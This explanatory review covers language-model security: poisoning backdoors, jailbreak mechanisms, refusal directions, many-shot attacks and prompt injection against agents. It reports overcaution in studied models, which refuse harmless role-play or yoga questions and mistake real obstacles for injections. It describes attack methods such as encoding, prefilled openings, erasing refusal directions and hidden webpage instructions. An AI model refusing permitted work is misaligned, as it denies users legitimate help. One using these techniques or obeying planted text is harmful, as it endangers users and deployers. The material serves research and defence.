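### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Safety training doesn't always remove problems introduced earlier. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived clean safety training. Souly and colleagues add that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that none of them came from pre-training. Their own study didn't test realistic safety training, but it found that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

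Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of this gap. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The hidden behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice.

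The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that a victim's own request might contain, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the largest agent issued it on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size.

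Hu and colleagues calculated these percentages by giving each prompt 32 tries and counting it as a success if any try worked. An agent that issued the command in only 8% of tries would therefore score about 93%. The score is relevant to an attacker who needs one success among many users, but it is not the chance that any one encounter goes wrong.

The experiment also used around half a million poisoned documents, far more than the 2025 study. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. So the figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to behaviour this harmful.

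It isn't clear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoned training data more strongly. They did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the model sizes and the later training, any of which might explain the disagreement.

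### Checking a model from someone else

An attacker can download an open-weight model, add a backdoor through further training or by editing some of its parameters, and publish the result under a plausible name. A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since its publisher released it, but not that the publisher's training data was clean, so the recipient has to examine the model itself.

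In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced research towards a scanner that detects backdoors in open-weight models. The scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise their training data. According to The Hacker News (2026), it first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce the internal patterns typical of a trigger. It works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it requires the model's files, so customers can't use it on a proprietary model.

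The scanner's first step can find almost nothing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on one backdoor in which only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the hidden behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *ToxScreen* that the scanning method also assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that are scattered through the text or change position.

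Hughes and colleagues also ran the broadest test of detection so far. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and gave the defender the parameters and a description of the behaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. The best method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This result overstates the method's accuracy, because they had put the trigger on the list of candidates.

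Automated searches like the one Zou and colleagues used for their suffixes found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger, which shows how hard it is to tell a planted weakness from a natural one. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. The models with a planted trigger had average scores within about 2.5% of those of clean models on standard benchmarks, although scores on one truthfulness test changed by up to 10%.

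Other researchers look for traces of backdoors in a model's parameters without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) identified four of five backdoored files, but it rated the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so that rating does not distinguish backdoored files from clean ones.

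False alarms matter because most files are presumably clean. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-ons for image generators for backdoors. It catches 96.55% of backdoored add-ons but also flags 10.95% of clean ones. If one add-on in 100 had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 would flag about 97 backdoored add-ons and 1,084 clean ones, so only about 8% of the warnings would be correct.

None of these methods can certify that a model is clean. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, which works whatever the trigger is.

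### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known real case is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew it in 2016, within a day of its launch, after users got it to post racist messages. The users acted openly and used no hidden trigger, and in some of the messages Tay was only repeating what they had told it to say.

The evidence for current models comes from experiments in which Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues all poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. None of the studies described here documents an outsider's poison causing a commercial model to produce harmful output. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and the provider might then mistake the result for an ordinary jailbreak.

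## Requests that get past refusal training

An attacker needs access to the training data or the model to plant a backdoor, but most jailbreaks only require sending the model a prompt. They work even when training went as the developer planned. The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that refusal training fails in two ways, through competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

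### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to discuss the weather. Every training example for this rule pairs a plain English question about rain, wind or temperature with a polite refusal. Like any chatbot, it has also been trained extensively to follow instructions.

A user asks the chatbot to write a scene in which a television forecaster presents tomorrow's weather. The chatbot can't both follow the user's instructions and obey the weather rule, so its answer depends on whether its training to follow instructions or its training to refuse has more influence on its response to this wording. Wei and colleagues call this *competing objectives*.

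Another user asks whether it will rain, but in a language that none of the refusal examples used. The chatbot learned the language in pre-training, so it understands the question and answers it. The input never triggered the refusal, so nothing had to outweigh it. This is *mismatched generalisation*, in which the model's abilities extend to a form of input that its refusal training does not cover.

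Wei and colleagues trace both failures to the way developers train models. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximise was roughly:

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. Another term rewarded the model for still predicting pre-training text well. So even during safety training, the developer was trading off safety against other goals. Mismatched generalisation arises more simply, because the pre-training data is far larger and more varied than the safety data.

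Vassilev and colleagues use the same two ideas to sort the jailbreaks that people write by hand, and describe gradual approaches separately:

- **Role-play** asks the model to adopt a character whose behaviour conflicts with its limits.
- **Constraints on the answer** call for an agreeable opening, or for a style in which refusals are unlikely.
- **Encoding** puts the request into a cipher or another notation that the model can still read.
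- **Rare languages** take the request outside the languages that the safety training covered.
- **Gradual approaches** begin with harmless-looking messages and move towards the harmful request over several turns.

### Tests on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the developers had already had a chance to train against similar requests. The researchers presented each request in 30 ways, including the plain request as a control, and labelled every output by hand. The table shows how often the model gave an on-topic answer.

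| Input | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Most effective public role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Instructions that rule out the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same instructions reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request, with an encoded answer | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| Success with at least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

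The reversed instructions are the best evidence for competing objectives. They resemble the originals in length and subject but no longer conflict with refusing, and they never worked. Weaker evidence comes from a similar comparison, in which asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase succeeded on 22% of 32 requests and asking for a plain greeting succeeded on 6%, a difference of only five requests.

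Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude also refused a harmless role-play request, so the training had blocked some legitimate use. Encoded requests still worked more than a third of the time.

Combining techniques also made attacks more successful. On Claude, asking for an agreeable opening never worked by itself, ruling out refusals worked on 16% of requests, and encoding worked on 38%, but all three together worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that this happens because a combination can fall outside what the safety training covered even when the model resists each technique alone.

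To check that the attacks weren't specific to the 32 requests, Wei and colleagues tried the best three on 317 new ones. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the new requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The labels cover only whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate or useful to a criminal. The models are also more than three years old, so the percentages don't show how vulnerable current products are.

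GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable to the encoded requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it answered 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and its output for another 91% was unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't solve the problem by themselves, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't recognize a harmful message if it can't decode it.

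Their explanation is still a hypothesis. They had no access to the companies' training data or parameters, and acknowledged they could confirm it only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

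Open-weight models allow more direct tests because researchers can see the probability of every token. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The researchers first tested base models, which have had no refusal training, on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had learned in pre-training that a refusal rarely turns into detailed help, so refusal training could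 achieve most of its effect by making a refusal the likely opening. In line with this, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with one of two stock phrases.

Qi and colleagues then compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. If p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v at some position, the KL divergence at that position is the sum over all tokens of:

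p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. When given the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

A model can look safe in testing even if refusal training has changed only how its answers begin. Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of producing the opening of a harmful answer, and a 0.8 probability of producing the rest once the opening is in place. The probability of the whole answer is 0.4. If training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of the rest, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.0008, and testers will almost never see it. But anyone who can get the opening in place still has a 0.8 chance of getting the rest.

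People who run an open-weight model can write the opening of the model's answer themselves, and in 2024 Anthropic also let customers do this through its API. Other users have to get the model to produce the opening, for instance by asking for an agreeable one or by adding a computed suffix to the request. A third method is to change the settings that control how the model picks each token and generate many answers until one does not start with a refusal.

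Ordinary training gives the model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful response. People who write ideal responses don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for continuing a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat that practice by fine-tuning it to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table gives the attack success rates before and after.

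| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The added training only slightly lowered the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the computed suffix still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so the opening can't fully explain that attack. All of these results come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and the researchers had to add their training to a finished model because Llama 2's original training process wasn't public.

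Later papers have tried to explain the pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that weakens at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for two standard training methods. A base model already continues an answer consistently once a long enough part of it is fixed, so training has little effect on the later tokens. Because the first update barely changes those tokens, the same condition holds for the next update, and so on.

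If the training method causes shallow refusals, a different method should produce deeper ones, and there is some evidence that it does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples for three models and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the new order, so standard training had some effect well beyond the first few tokens, but a much weaker one. The new order also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the response.

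### A direction for refusal

Another line of work looks at a model's activations. It produced the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues used to study computed suffixes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters:

1. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the instruction, at every layer of the network.
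2. They took the difference between the two averages, which gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position.
3. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions, with little effect on other behaviour.
4. They erased that direction from the activations throughout the model, or added it at one layer, and observed the answers.

If x is a set of activations and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, erasing it means replacing x with:

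x − (x · r) r

In two dimensions, with r pointing along the first axis, this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), removing the component along r and leaving the perpendicular component unchanged.

Erasing the direction made all the models far less likely to refuse harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On a benchmark of 159 harmful tasks, erasing the direction raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. Scores on general ability tests mostly changed little, but scores on a truthfulness test fell.

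On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, however, erasing the direction had a success rate of 62.9% without a system prompt but only 4.4% with the default one. With that prompt, something other than the erased direction seems to have kept most refusals in place. Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference.

Only someone with access to the model's parameters can erase a direction, but an input can have a similar effect, as Ball and colleagues showed with suffixes. Arditi and colleagues also tested this on Qwen 1.8B. One computed suffix reduced the activations along the refusal direction to roughly the level of a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length did not.

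Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents, which might be the decision to refuse or something like "harm" or "danger". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent harm and refusal differently. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared the activations at the end of the user's instruction with those a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that come before the model's answer.

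When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests it refused. After the formatting markers that follow the instruction, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and the decision to refuse at the later one. Removing the markers also reduced refusals, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3.

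Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether they could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from no to yes. The answer stayed no when they pushed along the refusal direction, although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. So steering can make a model refuse a request without changing how harmful the model judges it to be.

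Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. This fits the idea of competing objectives, in which the model detects the harm but another objective outweighs refusal. Mismatched generalisation should instead produce a weak harmfulness signal from the start, but this study offers little evidence on encoded requests because its jailbreaks were suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. Language coverage is another gap. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, points out that the original evidence for a refusal direction was in English.

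Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that there is only one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used optimisation instead of comparing averages to search for directions that increased refusals when added and allowed harmful answers when erased, with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones in which every direction controls refusal. Some directions also worked independently, meaning that changing one didn't alter the effect of the other. A defence that monitors a single direction could therefore miss an attack that uses another.

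Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions overlapped but were clearly different.

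Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, and at high strength it refused almost all harmless requests along with the harmful ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body. The choice mattered more when erasing a direction. Erasing one taken from general safety refusals overturned between 1.8% and 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test, depending on the model, while erasing one taken from all 11 kinds of refusal together overturned between 69.5% and 87.1%.

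One direction can be enough to control whether a model refuses, even though the model represents refusal in a more complicated way. Joad and colleagues tested three models of 7 billion to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones. Their results also count against using the direction as a defence, because strengthening it doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

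### Long inputs and long conversations

Language models can learn a task from examples in the input, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. More examples generally improve in-context learning. According to *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), researchers have seen consistent gains with inputs of up to a million tokens.

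In 2024, Anil and colleagues described an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills the input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question they want answered. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers it.

The effect of adding examples follows a regular curve. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful response, so that a lower L means a more likely response. As *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports, Anil and colleagues found a power law, which in its simplest form is:

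L = C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. The 2025 paper reproduced the relationship on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

With the invented values C = 4 and α = 0.5, one example gives an L of 4, and the response has a probability of about 2%. With 16 examples, L is 1 and the probability is 37%. With 256, L is 0.25 and the probability is 78%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves L, so adding examples always makes the response more likely.

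If extra safety training doubles C but leaves α unchanged, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. These may not fit in a model that accepts only short inputs, but a model that can take in several books at once has plenty of room. To remove the vulnerability, training would have to flatten the curve as well as raise it. Limiting the length of inputs would also work, but it would rule out the long documents and long lists of examples that make such models useful.

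A long conversation creates a related kind of pressure. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack called Crescendo, in which a person sends a series of seemingly harmless messages, adapting each one to the model's last answer, until the model gives a harmful response. Its inventors first wrote the messages by hand and then had another language model write them.

The weather chatbot shows why this might work. A user asks how clouds form, then how sailors read the sky, then what the sky over a certain harbour looks like today, and finally what a sailor there should expect tomorrow. Each question is close to the one before it. The chatbot's answers also become part of its input, where they may act like in-context examples of an assistant helpfully discussing nearly forbidden topics. If the refusal examples were all single questions, the training did not cover conversations that drift. A safeguard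 that checks each message separately has the same weakness.

### Image generators

Many image generators cannot refuse the way a chatbot does. In a typical design, one part of the system turns the user's description into numbers, and another starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers. This process always produces a picture. Developers can leave unwanted material out of the training data, but otherwise they rely mostly on filters that check the description, the finished picture or both.

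Competing objectives therefore matter less, since there is no trained refusal for an instruction to outweigh. There is still a mismatch, but it is between the filter and the generator. For example, a developer might forbid pictures of rain and block descriptions that mention it. A user then asks for a crowd with open umbrellas on a gleaming street. The filter finds nothing to block, but the generator has learned from its training pictures that umbrellas and wet streets go with rain, so it draws rain. A filter that checks the finished picture could catch this, whatever the wording of the request.

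Some products use a chatbot to interpret the request and write the description for the image generator. The chatbot can refuse, which adds a safeguard, but it can be jailbroken like any other chatbot.

### Assessing the request before answering

If a refusal depends on the first few tokens, one remedy is to train the model to write an assessment of the request, often with reference to a written safety policy, before it answers or refuses. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. In principle, this helps with both of the failures that Wei and colleagues described. The model is less likely to go along with a harmful role-play if it first works out what the role-play would produce, and if it decodes an encoded message in its assessment, it can apply the policy to the plain text.

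Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which gives some reason to expect this to work. If a model still represents a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal, an assessment could use that representation. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal from the model's activations. It did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier, across several kinds of jailbreak. The signal also largely survived further training that made the model accept harmful requests.

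*ShallowDefend* (2026) applies the idea to multi-turn conversations, using a model that writes an assessment, then a decision, then the answer. It repeats Qi and colleagues' comparison of token probabilities on versions of this model with and without safety alignment. The difference extends across the assessment, is greatest around the decision and then fades, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. The paper concludes that the design keeps the benefit of an early intervention and removes the single weak point that attackers exploit.

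That conclusion may be too strong. After the decision, the two versions make increasingly similar predictions, so the safety training affects the answer itself less and less. If an attacker can cause a wrong decision, the rest of the answer may be as vulnerable as it was in Llama 2. Someone running an open-weight model could also write the assessment and the decision for it, just as they could write the opening of an answer. The comparison also measures where training changed the model's probabilities, not how often attacks succeed.

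A model could also repeat the assessment partway through its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the formatting markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into an unfinished response and reads the activations at those markers. The longer a harmful response had become, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The activations at the last token of the response itself gave a much weaker signal. So even when refusal is shallow, the model still has information about the harm in the middle of an answer, but ordinary generation makes little use of it.

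## Instructions hidden in the content a model reads

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. NIST also calls prompt injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent.

### From a planted sentence to a changed summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a bread recipe, and the page's owner has added a sentence instructing AI systems to recommend a certain brand of flour.

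1. The owner hides the sentence from human visitors. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists the usual methods, which include shrinking the text to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, and putting it in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display.
2. The assistant's software fetches the page and extracts the text. If it discards size and colour, the hidden sentence now looks like any other line of the recipe.
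3. The software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens. Formatting markers show where each part begins, but the model processes the markers as tokens too.
4. The model predicts its answer from the whole sequence. Its training has made it likely to do what an instruction in its input asks, and the sentence about flour is an instruction.
5. The summary recommends the flour. The user never saw the sentence and takes the recommendation for part of the recipe.

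The assistant can't skip every instruction on the page. A good summary of a recipe, for example, should include "Preheat the oven." In other tasks, such as filling in a form according to its printed directions, the user wants the assistant to follow the document's instructions. The model should report, follow or ignore an instruction depending on what the user meant, which it has to infer from the same sequence of tokens that contains the instruction.

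Planted instructions are already on the open web. Google searched an archive of 2–3 billion pages a month and found pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, attempts to manipulate search results, and malicious instructions to steal data or delete files. According to Help Net Security, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are. The security company Forcepoint found instructions for a complete PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tooling.

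### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Vassilev and colleagues compare the attack to SQL injection, and the comparison holds for how the attack starts. If an online shop puts customers' search text into a database command, a malicious customer can add a command of their own.

Developers can stop this with a parameterised query. The shop sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before inserting the customer's text. It then treats the text only as a value to search for, whatever the text contains.

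A language model has no such blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. He writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some tokens as data and train the model to treat them differently, but this only makes the model tend to do so, whereas a database enforces the separation as a rule, and an attacker can try to outweigh the model's tendency.

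David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

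OpenAI takes a similar view. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* reports that when the company updated its ChatGPT Atlas browser in December 2025, it compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Neither statement is a proof, and David C, who is describing current models, says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be completely fixed. But he also points out that SQL injection, an easier problem, took a long time to address. It dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protection against it.

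### From harmful text to harmful action

If an assistant only writes summaries, a planted sentence can do no more than mislead the reader. An agent with tools can also be made to take harmful actions. It acts by writing text in a fixed format, such as the name of a tool followed by an email address and a message, and ordinary software then carries out the action. An attacker who can change the text can therefore change the action. David C advises developers to design for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

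OpenAI gives the example of an email that makes an agent forward sensitive documents when the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. The company also built GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful injections, and used it to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red practised in simulation and then made the live agent cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order.

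Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives further examples from public red-teaming competitions, in which agents could post passwords on social media, make private directories public or erase a user's files.

The user may not notice the attack, because most people read an agent's final answer and not the record of its steps. An agent can carry out the harmful action and still return a normal-looking answer, which the user is likely to accept. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a study of a large public competition, therefore treats concealment as part of the attack.

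Even a chatbot without obvious tools may be able to leak data. If its answer contains a link to an image on someone else's server, the user's browser may fetch the image automatically, and the image's web address can carry private text from the conversation. Google removes such images from Gemini's answers for this reason, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025).

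Some agents save notes in memory for later sessions. If a planted instruction gets into these notes, the agent may read it again weeks later, during a different task and with no sign of the page it came from. There is little evidence on how often this works. *AgentKillChain*, a benchmark for one agent design, found signs of unsafe behaviour in 1.39% of its tests, concentrated in certain kinds of attack, including memory poisoning. But it found none in scenarios where a planted memory was meant to lie dormant and take effect later. It scored the tests with fixed rules, which may have missed some cases.

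### Training models to rank instructions by source

One defence is to train the model to weigh instructions by their source. The developer's and deployer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text from web pages, emails and tools has no authority of its own. During training, developers give the model tasks with planted instructions and reward it for completing the tasks without following those instructions. In the bread example, it should summarise the recipe and leave out the flour.

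The training works best if the planted instructions are varied and difficult, which is why OpenAI built GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training this attacker by self-play, in which it and several defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red is rewarded when a defender fails in a valid way. The defenders are rewarded when they both resist the attack and finish the original task, so a model that refuses everything gets no reward.

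GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI has used its attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, and its own tests show large gains:

- One kind of attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.
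- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. If OpenAI uses "direct" as NIST does, these are instructions in the user's own input, so the figure says less about hidden text.
- Some 3.8% of a set of "stronger" injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

An outside benchmark shows less improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, measures how often at least one of several planted instructions works on a model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from July. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 20.8% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's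 best model of four months earlier. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but a model can become very good at resisting its own developer's attacks while improving much less against other people's.

Anthropic's models did better on the same benchmark. The probability that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, also thinks that developers' training is making these attacks much harder. He describes a test in which people emailed an agent and tried to make it reveal a stored secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked, even though the agent ran on the older Opus 4.6. But its system prompt explicitly prohibited revealing secrets or running commands from emails, so it's unclear how much the training contributed.

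OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives the company's newest figures, which cover the models that ChatGPT's paying and free users received in October 2026. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, relays them. On a test of instruction ranking, Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79%. On hidden instructions, they scored 97.13% and 95.80%, so about one planted instruction in 35 still worked on Sol. The report also mentions that, as a side effect of getting better at recognising tests, models sometimes mistake a genuine obstacle for a prompt injection. An agent that does this might ignore a real warning because it came from a tool.

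### Marking, detecting and asking the user

Developers can make the ranking easier to apply by marking untrusted text. Google inserts markers into emails and other outside content before Gemini reads them, a technique called spotlighting. David C cites Microsoft work in which marking data made injection harder, and notes that even simple tags around outside text can help. This defence also depends on training, because the model has to give the markers the right weight.

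A detector is a separate model that looks for planted instructions. It may read the incoming content, the agent's proposed action or both. Anthropic's "auto mode" reads both. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser had a success rate of 3.70% without these safeguards, and that with them no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

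The 3.70% figure probably counts attempts rather than scenarios, since 3.70% of 129 is not a whole number. The 129 scenarios are also too few to rule out a low rate of successful attacks. If attacks could succeed in 2% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 7% of the time.

Much of the gain may also come from the model itself. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the earlier Opus 4.8 in 31% of cases before safeguards were applied, though it may have counted cases differently.

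Attackers can adapt to a detector once they know about it. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Google says adaptive attacks make baseline defences ineffective, which is one reason it uses several layers of defence. Likewise, the defended Llama model stopped every standard attack but failed against most stronger ones.

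The user can be the last check. Gemini requires confirmation before some risky actions, so a planted instruction to delete a calendar would trigger a confirmation prompt before anything was deleted. This helps only if the user can recognise the request as strange, and it works less well if prompts appear so often that people approve them without reading.

### Restricting what the agent may do

David C recommends putting most of the effort into limits that ordinary software enforces, which hold even when the model has followed a planted instruction. He cites a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in a discussion on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the user's files, so under this rule an agent that has just read a stranger's email can't either.

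The rule is easy to enforce, but it blocks some useful tasks. For example, a user may want an agent to read a customer's email, look up the order in a private database and reply. The agent would lose access to the database after reading the email.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design intended to avoid this drawback by separating planning from reading. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a plumber's address in an email and send him a floor plan.

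1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's email, extracts the address and sends the floor plan to it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
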